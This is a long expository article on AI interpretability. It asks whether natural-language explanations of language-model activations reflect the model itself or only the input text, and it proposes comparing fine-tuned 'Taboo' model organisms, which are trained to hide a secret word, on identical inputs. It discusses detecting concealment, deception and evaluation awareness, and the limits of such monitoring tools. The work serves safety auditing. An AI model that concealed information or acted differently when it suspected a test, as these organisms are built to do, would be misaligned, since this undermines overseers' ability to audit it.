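# Do explanations of activations change when the model changes? Comparing models on identical inputs

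## What activation explanations are and why their source is in doubt

A large language model takes in text and computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next. In the process, it produces long lists of numbers called activations, which no human can read directly. Interpretability research tries to find out what these activations represent. Its older tools give limited answers. A probe is a small classifier that returns one label for one property, and the logit lens turns an intermediate activation into a ranking of likely next words. Since about 2024, researchers have also built tools that describe an activation in sentences, such as "the user is probably a nurse". *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, groups these tools with probes and the logit lens as ways of understanding a model's intermediate representations.

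Activation explanations appeal to people checking a model for hidden aims because reading a paragraph is much easier than training a classifier for every aim they can think of. But readers can't tell from the paragraph where its content came from. The tool that writes it is a language model with broad general knowledge, and the activation vector often holds enough information to reconstruct the original text. So the explanation may describe the state of the model under study, or only the text that model was processing, or something the tool would have written regardless of the vector. One way to find out is to give different models the same text and compare the explanations.

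### Layers, positions and activations

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or fragments of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a small model and eighty or so in a large one. Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, write out one layer as two additions, which in slightly simplified notation are:

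aₗ = hₗ₋₁ + Attention(hₗ₋₁), then hₗ = aₗ + MLP(aₗ)

Here hₗ stands for the vectors after layer l, one per token. Attention moves information between token positions, while the MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small network) works on each position separately. Both add their output to the vector already at each position, and researchers call this running total across layers the residual stream. An activation is the vector in that stream at one layer and one token position, usually with several thousand entries.

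Attention in these models is causal, meaning that each position draws only on itself and on earlier positions. The activation at layer l and token i is therefore a function of two things:

h = F(W; x₁, …, xᵢ)

where W stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, and x₁ to xᵢ are the tokens up to and including the current one. Nothing further along in the text can leak in. And if two models of the same design process exactly the same tokens, any difference between their activations (rounding errors aside) comes from W.

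### Fine-tuned copies and the Taboo organisms

The easiest way to get two such models is to fine-tune one, which means training it further on a smaller, specialised dataset. The original model is the one before fine-tuning, whether it is a raw pretrained network or a chat assistant. Many researchers fine-tune with low-rank adapters (LoRA). They leave a large weight matrix M unchanged, train two thin matrices B and A, and compute with M + BA instead. At rank 8, B has only eight columns and A has eight rows, so the change is small to store and easy to remove.

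A model organism is a model that researchers deliberately fine-tune to have a known behaviour or secret, so that they can check other people's findings about it against the truth. The usual example in work on activation explanations is based on the party game Taboo. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Gemma 2 9B, a chat model from Google, to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. They used rank-8 adapters to make twenty of these Taboo organisms, each with a different common English noun as its secret word. The training conversations last three to five turns, with the assistant giving hints and the user guessing wrong or asking for more. The secret word appears in neither the training data nor the prompt, so the model has to infer it from the hints it learns to give.

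In a follow-up, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) tested whether their organisms had learned their secret words by asking them to hint at any word they liked. A model with no secret should hint at different words, while a successful organism should hint at its own word every time. The organisms scored about as well as the original model did with the secret written into its prompt. The researchers also mixed in ten times as much unrelated chat data as secret-bearing data, because a small, narrow training set can leave artificial traces in the activations that make the secret unrealistically easy to read.

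A weakness of this design is that the hints make the secret word guessable. When Cywiński and colleagues showed a Taboo model's hints to a second, ordinary model, it guessed the word at least once in ten tries for 95% of the organisms. An explanation that names the secret is therefore weak evidence if the activation comes from a position after the hints, because the text up to that point already gives the word away. Positions in the user's opening message, or in the fixed formatting tokens just before the reply, make a much fairer test. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, have since trained organisms of the same kind from four open models, for the words moon, ship and snow.

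### How a vector becomes a sentence

A verbalizer is a language model that takes an activation as input and writes a description of it or answers a question about it. The model that produced the activation is the target model. The verbalizer usually starts as a copy of the target, or of the original model the target was derived from.

The simplest verbalizers need no training. *Patchscopes* (Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues, 2024) runs the target model on some text and copies the activation at one layer and one token. It then gives the verbalizer a second prompt that asks for a description and contains a placeholder, such as "Tell me facts about X". While the verbalizer processes this prompt, the method replaces its activation at the placeholder with the copied vector, which is called patching, and lets it continue generating. If the two models differ, a learned linear map can first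 convert the vector from one model's format to the other's.

They ran Vicuna 13B on the text "Diana, Princess of Wales" and patched in the last token's activation from successive layers. The explanations from layers 1 and 2 described a country in the United Kingdom. The one from layer 4 described a title held by female sovereigns or queens consort, and the one from layer 6 described Diana herself, including the years of her birth and death and her marriage to Prince Charles.

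The text contained only a name and a title, so it is unclear where the years came from. The vector at layer 6 may already have carried "1961–1997", or it may have carried just enough to yield "Diana", with the rest of the verbalizer's computation adding the years from what any large language model has stored about her. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that computation after the patch can add information. Their method shows what one can decode from a vector with the verbalizer's help, which is a weaker claim than that the vector itself contains it. The method does guarantee that nothing more of the original text gets in after the patch.

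Chen and colleagues arrived at much the same procedure independently. They put the activation into a request for a summary, and they noticed that the output often ran on past anything the vector could support. So they scored each generated word by the difference between two probabilities:

score = P(word | prompt, earlier words, activation) − P(word | prompt, earlier words)

If a vector supports "Mount Everest" and the verbalizer then writes that it is a popular tourist attraction, the later words should score low, since they follow from "Mount Everest" with or without the activation. The score helps separate words that depend on the activation from words that follow from the preceding text. It can't show whether the activation contributed something about the target model or only a trace of the input text.

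Training makes verbalizers much better. Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced the usual training method, LatentQA, in 2024. Each training example combines an activation, a question and an answer, and trustworthy answers are hard to find. To get them, the researchers gave the target model a system prompt (an instruction at the top of a chat) that assigns it a trait, such as acting like a pirate. According to Anthropic's description of the data, a model with access to the system prompt then writes the answers. The verbalizer gets only the activations and a question such as "What is the assistant's tone?", and learns to answer correctly.

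Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, scaled this up to about a million examples. They kept the system-prompt questions, added yes/no questions adapted from seven classification datasets, and added a task that needs no labels: given the activations of a short run of tokens, predict up to twenty tokens that came just before or just after. An activation oracle, their name for the result, takes one or many activations together with any question in plain language. After the oracle's second layer, each activation v enters at its own placeholder by the rule

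h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

so that v, rescaled to the length of the vector h already there, joins h instead of replacing it. The oracle sees activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way up the target model during training. Those activations all come from the original model. Karvonen and colleagues nevertheless got their oracles to name the secret words of some Taboo organisms, whose activations the oracles had never met in training. Training an oracle on the organisms themselves can backfire: *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that acquired blind spots for particular concepts in this way.

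### Natural language autoencoders

LatentQA and the methods derived from it require someone to know the right answer in advance. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduced a method without that requirement. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models. The verbalizer turns an activation h into a short text z, and the reconstructor uses only z to produce a vector ĥ as close to h as possible. If ĥ is close to h, z must have carried much of the information in h.

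The verbalizer and the reconstructor both begin as copies of the target model, with the reconstructor cut off at the layer under study and fitted with a learned linear output. Training these copies directly fails because the verbalizer has never been given a mid-model activation in place of a word, so it writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore used a warm start. They cut text snippets off at random points, took the activation at the last token, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize the text up to that token. They then trained the verbalizer to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

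Then comes reinforcement learning. For each activation the verbalizer writes candidate descriptions, and each candidate earns a reward of −‖h − ĥ‖², the negative of the squared reconstruction error. Descriptions that let the reconstructor get closer become more likely. The reconstructor meanwhile trains on the new descriptions, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer's language from drifting too far. The usual measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

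FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here E is the average over many activations and h̄ is the mean activation. An FVE of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than guessing the mean every time. The warm start typically gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs reached 0.6 to 0.8.

It is worth being clear about what that number leaves open. Nothing in the reward asks whether a description is true, or whether it concerns the target model as opposed to the text. The reconstructor began as part of the target model itself. If a description quoted the input, the reconstructor could process the quotation and land near the right vector, so a high FVE is compatible with a verbalizer that does little except copy. The warm start pushes in that direction too, since it teaches the verbalizer to produce text summaries. (The instructions to Claude did ask for what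 a model would be "thinking about" at that point, but Claude had only the text to go on.)

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find that some explanations quote the context verbatim. They argue that copying cannot fully account for the explanations, because each is under 500 tokens and the training contexts are longer. This rules out copying the whole context, but an explanation could still copy the last few sentences, which may matter most for the activation.

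An NLA also reads only one layer, typically about two thirds of the way up, and the information an auditor wants may be in another layer. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on six Taboo organisms, an NLA trained on layer 24 named the secret word more reliably when given an activation from an earlier layer. A secret's absence from an explanation is therefore weak evidence that the target model lacks it.

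### Three places an explanation can come from

Suppose someone fine-tunes a model on invented news reports that the ferry to Gotland now has a green hull. The model then processes the sentence "The ferry to Gotland leaves at nine", and a verbalizer describes the activation at the last word as "a nine o'clock departure to a Swedish island, aboard a green ship".

The nine o'clock departure is in the sentence, so anyone with the text could have written that part. The green ship is not mentioned in the sentence and is not real, so unless the verbalizer guessed it by chance, it can only have come from the fine-tuned model. The source of the Swedish island is harder to identify. The target model has surely stored the fact that Gotland is Swedish and may have used it here, but the verbalizer has stored it too and could have added it after recovering only the word "Gotland".

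Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, make the same distinctions between the input text, the verbalizer's own knowledge, and what they call privileged information, which one can get by inspecting the target model's internal states but not from its inputs and outputs. Reading activations is worthwhile only if it provides privileged information.

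Real explanations contain many details that are absent from the input. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on a passage about Korean historical records, the explanation incorrectly described the passage as mentioning the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle of the period. The verbalizer began as a copy of the target, so both networks presumably encode the association between the records and the chronicle, and we can't tell from the explanation alone which one supplied it.

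Anthropic's researchers also describe a subtler hypothetical case, in which a model's activation contains several clues about a user but the model has not combined them. The oracle combines them and reports that the user is Irish, so its explanation includes a conclusion that was not in the activation.

### Text inversion

Text inversion means answering by recovering the text near an activation instead of reporting the target model's state. This is a practical concern because activation oracles spend most of their training predicting the tokens around an activation, a task close to text inversion.

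Li and colleagues tested how well a model could answer questions used to evaluate verbalizers from the input text alone. They took six question sets on which earlier work had shown verbalizers succeeding, with questions such as which currency a country uses. They compared a LatentQA-trained verbalizer with a plain copy of the same model that received the input text and the question but no activations. With Llama 3.1 8B, both averaged 0.64, while Patchscopes averaged 0.38. With Ministral 8B, the plain model averaged 0.68 and the verbalizer 0.61. Succeeding on these questions therefore did not require access to the activations.

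Li and colleagues also checked that the text can be recovered from the activations. They trained a separate model to turn activations back into text, ran it on the target's activations, and gave the imperfect reconstruction to an ordinary Llama model along with the question. This procedure scored at least as well as the trained verbalizer on four of the six sets and worse on the two about athletes. The experiment shows that inversion would be enough to explain most of the verbalizers' scores, though it doesn't prove that they work that way. Li and colleagues then built PersonaQA, a dataset of invented people, to distinguish the possible sources.

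*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (Jakkli et al., 2026) tests the publicly released activation oracles for the Qwen3 models on three tasks designed so that recovering nearby text could not help.

Jakkli and colleagues found that the oracle performed at or near chance on three tasks. In the first, it had to give the answer to an arithmetic problem using activations from after the target model had read the problem but before it had written any of the answer. The oracle produced the same few numbers whatever the problem was. In the second, a user's stated preference had changed the target model's answer, and the written reasoning justified the new answer without mentioning the user. The oracle could not reliably tell these transcripts from honest ones. The third used logic puzzles with a vital piece of information missing, and the oracle could not identify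 what was missing.

Oracles did better at explaining why a reasoning model suddenly backtracks. But when the experimenters edited the earlier reasoning to change the cause, they found that the correct answers mostly restated keywords near the activation. Many answers were also too vague to be wrong. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of free-text answers are too generic to check, and points out that an oracle's answer doesn't show how certain the oracle is.

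Besides text inversion, Jakkli and colleagues found a second problem when they asked oracles about topics on which Chinese models censor themselves: the answers came mostly from the oracle's own pretraining knowledge. An oracle built from Qwen3 has much the same stored facts as the Qwen3 model it examines, so a correct statement about a suppressed event shows very little about what the activation held. Their remedy is an ablation, which means asking the same question with no activation to see whether the answer stays the same. They did find real signal on tasks closer to the oracles' training. For instance, the oracles could detect a slight artificial push to the target's activations before any effect showed in its text.

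*Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) softens part of this verdict. It points out that the Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to almost any yes/no question, so their accuracy is near chance even if the underlying probabilities carry information. On a task about detecting undue deference to the user, the original oracle got 50% of answers right, but ranking the cases by the probability it gave "Yes" relative to "No" produced an AUC of 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

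That is a substantial correction for the user-preference result. It doesn't affect the arithmetic task, where the oracle had to produce a number. We also can't tell from a good AUC which source the signal came from. Bauer and colleagues tried to eliminate inversion by training oracles on questions about the later part of a model's reasoning that are hard to answer from the text of the earlier part. The new oracles were less vague and hallucinated less, though Bauer and colleagues call the gain in capability marginal.

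These tests mostly keep the model fixed and vary the task, so the experimenter has to find questions that cannot be answered from the surrounding text, which are scarce and easy to get wrong. With the Taboo organisms, the experimenter can instead keep the text fixed and vary the model, by running the same hint-free prompt through the organism whose secret is "moon" and the one whose secret is "ship". The same verbalizer then reads both activations. If it only recovers the text, or only draws on its own knowledge, it should not produce "moon" for one and "ship" for the other. The comparison therefore tests whether the explanation changes with the model, and whether it changes in the right way.

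## What changing the model while keeping the text can and cannot prove

Three things determine an explanation of an activation: the text, the target model and the verbalizer. As a formula,

E = G(V; F(W; x))

where x is the text up to the token in question, W stands for the target model's weights and V for the verbalizer's. F(W; x) is the activation, as before, and G is the verbalizer's computation, which turns the activation into an explanation E. (The verbalizer's instructions matter too, but it is easy to use the same ones throughout.) A fixed-input comparison changes W and leaves x and V alone. Since W can reach the verbalizer only through the activation, a change in E beyond chance means that the activation carried something that depends on the model.

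### What each source predicts

Suppose a verbalizer does nothing but text inversion, so that it recovers x from the activation and writes its answer from x. As long as it recovers x equally well from both models' activations, W has no way to affect the answer. The same goes for a verbalizer that writes from its own stored knowledge, whether it ignores the activation or recovers the topic and fills in the rest. The explanation can change with W only if it draws on something that W adds to the activation and that x alone doesn't determine. The predictions for changing one thing at a time are:

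| Source of the content | Change only the text | Change only the target model | Change only the verbalizer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The text | Changes | Stays the same | Stays the same |
| The verbalizer's own knowledge | Changes if the new text brings up another topic | Stays the same | Changes where the verbalizers know different things |
| The target model's state | Changes if the new text puts the model in another state | Changes where the models differ | Stays the same |

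Changing the text can't show which source an explanation comes from, because the explanation could change whatever its source. Changing the verbalizer isolates the effect of the verbalizer's own knowledge, and changing the target model isolates the effect of the target's state, which is what an auditor wants to know about. These predictions assume that every verbalizer can read every model equally well, which is often false.

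Real explanations mix claims from different sources, so the predictions apply to each claim separately. For example, the explanation for the model fine-tuned on false reports about the Gotland ferry's green hull might be "a nine o'clock departure to a Swedish island, aboard a green ship". If the original model processes the same sentence, the explanation should still mention the nine o'clock departure but not the green ship. It should also still mention the Swedish island, because both target models encode the fact that Gotland is Swedish, so the source of that claim remains unclear.

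The comparison can trace a claim to the target model only where the two models differ. This is a serious restriction because a fine-tuned model shares nearly everything with its original. A claim that stays the same may correctly report something both models represent, or it may be copied from the input text.

### The precedent in image recognition

The idea of testing explanations by changing the weights comes from computer vision. A saliency map is a heat map that is supposed to show which parts of an image mattered to a classifier. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposed replacing the classifier's trained weights with random ones and computing the map again for the same image. If the map stays the same, it can't reflect what the classifier learned. The paper gives the example of the function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. A gradient-based explanation of this function is the pair (w₁, w₂),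 so it has to change when the weights do.

Two widely used methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, failed because their maps did not depend on the model's parameters, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review of the field. Both had done well on other measures. The review also describes a companion test, which compares the original classifier with one trained on the same images with shuffled labels. This is closer to a comparison of model organisms, since both networks were trained but learned different things.

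In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into a large dictionary of candidate concepts, on both trained and randomly initialised Pythia language models. In many settings, automatic scores for how well these concepts can be explained were similar for the two. The scores failed to distinguish the models, but the explanations themselves may have differed a lot. This is a good reason to compare the content of explanations for two models rather than their scores.

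Comparing a model with a random network can only show whether an explanation changes, because nobody knows what a correct explanation of the random network would be. Researchers know what they trained into a model organism, so they can also check whether the explanation changes in the right way.

### What counts as an appropriate change

To respond appropriately to a change of model, an explanation must change where the models differ, change in a way that matches the known difference, and stay the same where the models agree.

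In the ferry example, the two models' explanations of "The ferry to Gotland leaves at nine" should differ. The fine-tuned model's explanation should mention green, or at least a ship of an unusual colour. If it describes a Norwegian bus timetable, the change would show only that fine-tuning disturbed the activation somehow. On a bread recipe, both explanations should be about bread. A green ship there might be a real trace of the fine-tuning, but it would be a poor description of how the model is processing the recipe.

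To check the direction of a change, researchers need to decide in advance what would count as a hit. This is easy when the difference is a single word. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) counts an explanation as a hit only if it contains the secret as a whole word. It separately counts words that suggest concealment, such as "hint" or "secret", but advises caution about those results because they depend on which words are on the list. Broader traits, such as a tendency to give reckless advice, leave still more room for generous scoring.

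It is harder to check that an explanation stays the same where the models agree, because two models can produce the same output from different activations. This is especially difficult with the Taboo organisms. As Torrielli and colleagues point out, an organism conceals its word for the whole transcript, so we can't be confident that the secret should be absent from the explanation at any point in the text. For these organisms it makes more sense to check whether the explanations agree on particular claims. The organism and its original model process the same user message, so their explanations should agree about what the user wants, even if only one of them contains the secret.

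The test also needs inputs on which the models differ. Li and colleagues suggest collecting inputs to which the target model and the verbalizer give different answers when each receives only the text. If the verbalizer's answer changes once it has the target's activations, that may indicate that it is reporting the target's knowledge, but only if the new answer matches the target's. If the verbalizer alone answers that a ferry's hull is white and the target answers that it is green, a switch to green is good evidence, unlike a switch to red.

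Li and colleagues propose creating a disagreement between the target and the verbalizer by fine-tuning the target, as they do with invented people in PersonaQA, or by using models whose training data end at different dates. A fixed-input comparison needs a disagreement between two targets. The strongest design would use two targets that disagree and a verbalizer that has no information of its own on the subject.

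### Separating reading from guessing

The Taboo organisms' secret words are common English nouns, so a verbalizer might write one by chance. The cross-organism control measures how often this happens. Suppose a researcher has three organisms, with the secrets "lamp", "river" and "bread". She runs the same hint-free prompts through each organism and the original model, and collects 100 explanations per model from a single verbalizer. The invented counts below show how many explanations contain each word.

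| Target model | "lamp" | "river" | "bread" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lamp organism | 31 | 1 | 40 |
| River organism | 2 | 24 | 38 |
| Bread organism | 1 | 2 | 42 |
| Original model | 1 | 2 | 39 |

Judged by the diagonal alone, the verbalizer does best on the bread organism. But it writes "bread" almost as often for the other two organisms, and for the original model, which has no secret at all. The useful comparison runs down each column, where the word stays the same and the model changes:

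gap = (rate for the word's own organism) − (average rate for the other organisms)

The gap is 29.5 percentage points for "lamp", 22.5 for "river" and 3 for "bread". With 100 independent explanations per organism, the standard error of the "bread" gap is about 6 points, so there is no evidence that the verbalizer read anything about bread. If it were guessing throughout, all the rows would look alike, even if it guessed some words more often than others.

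Comparing along a row would give the wrong answer. For the lamp organism, "bread" scores higher than "lamp", 40 to 31, even though "lamp" is the word the verbalizer is picking up. The diagonal average of 32% is also misleading, because the guessed word contributes the most to it.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues found that their verbalizers output "book" and, to a lesser extent, "song" for all the Taboo organisms, which explains the high hit rates on the organisms that really have those secrets.

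A clean diagonal is very hard to explain without some information from the target model, because the same text and verbalizer produced several different answers, each matching the right organism. But it doesn't show that the organism is using its secret at that moment, because a verbalizer that picked up only the constant trace that narrow fine-tuning can leave would produce the same diagonal as one that reported what the model was currently computing.

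### How the comparison can go wrong

The easiest mistake is to let each model write its own reply and then explain the activations on those replies. The moon organism may hint at something in the night sky and the ship organism at something that carries cargo. Text inversion is then enough to get both secrets right, because the texts differ. Researchers can avoid this by using only positions before the reply, or by writing one reply and feeding it to every model. The second option puts each model in the middle of a reply it might never have written, and an explanation might partly reflect that mismatch.

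Another mistake is to train a separate verbalizer for each target model, since then W and V both change. This matters for natural language autoencoders (NLAs) because the verbalizer normally starts as a copy of its target. The verbalizer of an NLA trained for the moon organism would start with that organism's weights, and might write "moon" without using the activation. Torrielli and colleagues avoid the problem by loading each organism's adapter onto the original model and applying the original model's verbalizer unchanged. A laboratory that already has one verbalizer per model can apply each one to every model's activations. If every verbalizer writes the secret word when applied to the organism trained on it, they are reading the word from the activations. A verbalizer that writes the same secret word for every model is supplying it from its own weights.

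Explanations can differ between two models because of sampling noise alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sample explanations at temperature 1, meaning the verbalizer picks each word at random according to its probabilities. Two explanations of the same activation will therefore differ in wording, and often in their invented details. To tell whether two models differ, one has to explain each activation several times and check whether the explanations vary more between models than within one.

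The results also depend on how one counts repeated explanations. Blasi Núñez and colleagues usually draw four per vector at temperature 0.7 and define two hit rates: the share of single explanations that name the target word, and the share of vectors for which at least one of the four does. The second reflects what an auditor who reads all four would find, but it also counts more lucky guesses. A word that appears by chance in 10% of explanations will appear in at least one of four for 1 − 0.9⁴ = 34% of vectors. Torrielli and colleagues instead always take the most likely next token. That removes the randomness, but it leaves only one explanation per activation, and a tiny change in the vector could change which of two almost equally likely words appears.

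More prompts don't always mean more data. Activations at positions before the user's message are identical whatever the user writes, so a hundred prompts give the same vector a hundred times. Blasi Núñez and colleagues give this as the reason their hit rates at these positions are mostly 0% or 100%. The standard error in the invented example would be far too small at these positions, because the hundred explanations would all describe one activation.

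Finally, the fine-tuned model's activations may be unlike any the verbalizer was trained on. Fine-tuning moves activations away from the training examples by an amount that Blasi Núñez and colleagues call the activation shift. The verbalizer might respond with generic or garbled text, so the explanations would change without being informative. Requiring explanations to change towards the known difference protects well against this, since a verbalizer that was merely failing on unfamiliar activations would not be expected to produce "ship" for the ship organism and "moon" for the moon organism. The other organisms serve as controls because they went through the same fine-tuning with a different word.

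An unchanged explanation is harder to interpret. The models may not differ at that position, or the verbalizer may only be recovering the text. The models may also differ in a form unfamiliar to the verbalizer, or in a layer it can't read. An unchanged explanation is therefore only weak evidence that the verbalizer doesn't read the model, while a change in the right direction is strong evidence that it does.

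### Identifying an activation without describing it

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives an argument for doubting that the explanations describe the models' states correctly, even if the comparison yields the right word for every organism. The argument is about NLAs, but part of it applies to any verbalizer.

An NLA's training rewards a description for helping the reconstructor rebuild the activation, not for being true, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge.

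Šekrst and Geld then argue that the reconstructor only needs to identify an activation to rebuild it. They imagine a description that ties a state to apologetic words such as "sorry" and adds that the model is choosing to break bad news gently. The first part identifies the activation, and the second characterises it by claiming what the state does. If the apologetic words are enough to identify the activation, the characterisation can be deleted without making the reconstruction worse. It can also be replaced with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. If the characterisation does affect the reconstruction, it is rewarded for moving the vector closer to the target, whether or not it is true.

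The argument depends mostly on this step. Šekrst and Geld acknowledge that a characterisation that adds nothing is a limiting case. The available measurements suggest that rewarding reconstruction rewards truth only weakly, even if true descriptions usually bring the reconstructor closer to the activation than false ones do.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested a released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B on 40 conversations. The NLA's reconstructor turned different explanations of an activation into vectors, which were compared to see which was closest to the real activation. The vector from the NLA's own explanation was closest in all 320 comparisons with explanations of activations from other conversations. Another model then rewrote the explanations to make a single claim false, for instance by changing "trademark" to "copyright". The original explanation's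 vector was closer than the altered one's only 60.2% of the time, with a standard error of 6.7 points and chance at 50%.

Substituting another conversation's account increased the reconstruction's error by about 24 degrees. A light paraphrase that kept every claim true increased it by 1.78 degrees on average, and falsifying one claim increased it by only 0.06. The reconstructor was thus more sensitive to a light paraphrase than to a false claim.

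Denamganaï had to assume that the NLA's original explanations were true. NLAs often invent details, so some of the claims were probably false before they were altered, and there is no reason to expect the reconstructor to favor those over the altered versions. The 60% figure may therefore be somewhat too pessimistic.

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reached a similar result with a different method. Dingeto took 1,517 specific claims from explanations by a released NLA for the same model and flipped them one at a time. The reconstruction got noticeably worse for about 2% of them. This is a lower bound, since the method is not very sensitive. In a control, it recovered a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. The reconstruction score held up under paraphrasing but fell sharply when Dingeto masked the content words, which suggests that it depends on the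 gist of an explanation and very little on the details.

Dingeto also built toy models in which the true content of every activation is known. Verbalizers and reconstructors trained together on these models developed private codes, in which the reconstructor relied on false wording, so a false claim can improve the score. A separately trained reconstructor mostly did not rely on that wording. Denamganaï looked for something similar in the released NLA and found little. Having an outside model reword the explanations lowered the score by only about 2% of the drop caused by substituting another activation's explanation.

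These experiments mostly concern claims about the text, which one can check by reading it. Claims about what the model is doing are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend treating explanations as hypotheses and confirming them by other means. In their final step, Šekrst and Geld reply that for hidden aims and strategic deception, the main reason for wanting such a tool, there is usually nothing to confirm an explanation against. The exception is a model organism, in which researchers have planted the aim or deception themselves.

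A fixed-input comparison uses this exception and answers much of the objection. It checks the explanation against a fact about the model's training, so it doesn't matter how easily a false claim could yield a good reconstruction. It can also test single claims, such as whether each of two organisms represents "moon" or "ship" on the same text. Denamganaï argues that seeing activations as well as the transcript can help only with claims that the transcript leaves open. A claim about the secret word is one of these, because the transcript is the same for both organisms. Šekrst and Geld themselves cite the saliency-map result in arguing for independent checks.

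However, the comparison confirms only the part of a claim that varies with the model. Suppose the explanation is that the model is hiding the word "ship". With the moon organism as the target, "ship" should change to "moon", but "hiding" should stay, since both organisms hide their words. Testing "hiding" would require a third model that often talks about ships but isn't hiding anything. Explanations of its activations should still mention ships, but no longer concealment. In principle, one could test any characterisation this way by building two models that differ only in that respect. This seems feasible for words and simple habits. It is much less clear how to build two models that differ in a belief but not in anything that merely accompanies it.

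Šekrst and Geld raise the same difficulty about evaluation awareness, a model's unspoken suspicion that it is in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLA explanations mention this suspicion more often on evaluation transcripts than on real conversations, and less often after they made the prompts more realistic. Šekrst and Geld accept that some state of the model tracks the difference, but they point out that a state representing artificial-looking prompts or benchmark formatting would do the same, so the evidence doesn't show that the state is a belief about being in a test. Changing the model instead of the text wouldn't settle this. If fine-tuning on material about AI evaluations made the explanations mention tests more often, the model might have become suspicious, or it might just have acquired a strong association with the topic.

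Claims about beliefs and reasons do have testable consequences for behaviour. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* describes one test. Qwen3-8B gets thirty multiple-choice questions in which a black square marks the correct option, followed by one in which the square marks a wrong option. When the model answers the last question incorrectly, the researchers remove the square to find out whether it caused the error. A judge then uses an NLA explanation to decide whether the square misled the model. Scores improved during the first hundred training steps, but neither further training nor a better NLA design raised them further. The paper also cites an experiment by Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs and other activation-based methods were no better than the transcript alone at predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Activations may contain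 little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt.

Šekrst and Geld suggest a more direct check on characterisations. A researcher edits the doubtful clause and has the reconstructor turn both versions of the explanation into vectors. If the vectors are the same, the reconstruction score does not support the clause. If they differ, the researcher adds the difference to the target model's activation and checks whether the model's behaviour changes in the way the clause implies. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with a rhyming couplet that Claude Opus 4.6 was going to end with "rabbit". They changed the rabbit in the explanation to a mouse and edited the related words to match, and the altered activation changed the rhyme about half the time. Šekrst and Geld take such results to show that the state influences the output, but not whether "belief" or "plan"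 is the right name for it.

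## Experiments in which the two models know different facts

Differences in factual knowledge are convenient to study because a researcher can create them and then know what a truthful explanation of each model's activations should contain. For example, a researcher can teach one model, but not another, that an invented person comes from an invented country. Li and colleagues ran several experiments of this kind, and their verbalizers did badly. Karvonen and colleagues later repeated one of the experiments with verbalizers that had much more training, and got a more encouraging result.

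### When both models know the same facts

On ordinary facts, such as the currency of a country, a copy of Llama 3.1 8B that saw only the text (the zero-shot baseline) did as well as Li and colleagues' trained verbalizer, and text reconstructed from the activations served just as well as the original. An answer counted as correct if the right word appeared in the first 20 tokens of the output. The scores on the six question sets were:

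| Question set | Trained verbalizer | Original text only | Reconstructed text only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Currency of a country | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Country of a food | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Position of an athlete | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Sport of an athlete | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Company behind a product | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| Constellation of a star | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Average | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

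The two text-only columns never differ by more than 0.01, so the activations preserved almost everything in the text that mattered for these questions. The model that reconstructed the text was trained on 8.8 million passages. Given every token's activation from layer 15, it reproduced the input nearly word for word, with a BLEU score (a measure of overlapping wording) of 95 out of 100. With only the last token's activation, the best score was 13. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" came back as "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005", the right kind of event but the wrong place. An ordinary model given these poor reconstructions still beat Patchscopes on five of the six sets when Patchscopes got the same single activation and only one attempt.

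The trained verbalizer did beat the text-only model on the two athlete sets, by statistically significant margins. This could be a sign of privileged information, but it could also be an effect of answer length. Li and colleagues note that untrained models tend to give long answers, which can pass the 20-token limit before they get to the point, while LatentQA training teaches a verbalizer to be brief.

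The wording of the question also affects the verbalizer's answer, sometimes more than the activations do. For example, one passage was about a New Zealand fifty-cent coin, but when the question included the premise that the official currency must be the shekel, the trained verbalizer gave an answer consistent with that premise.

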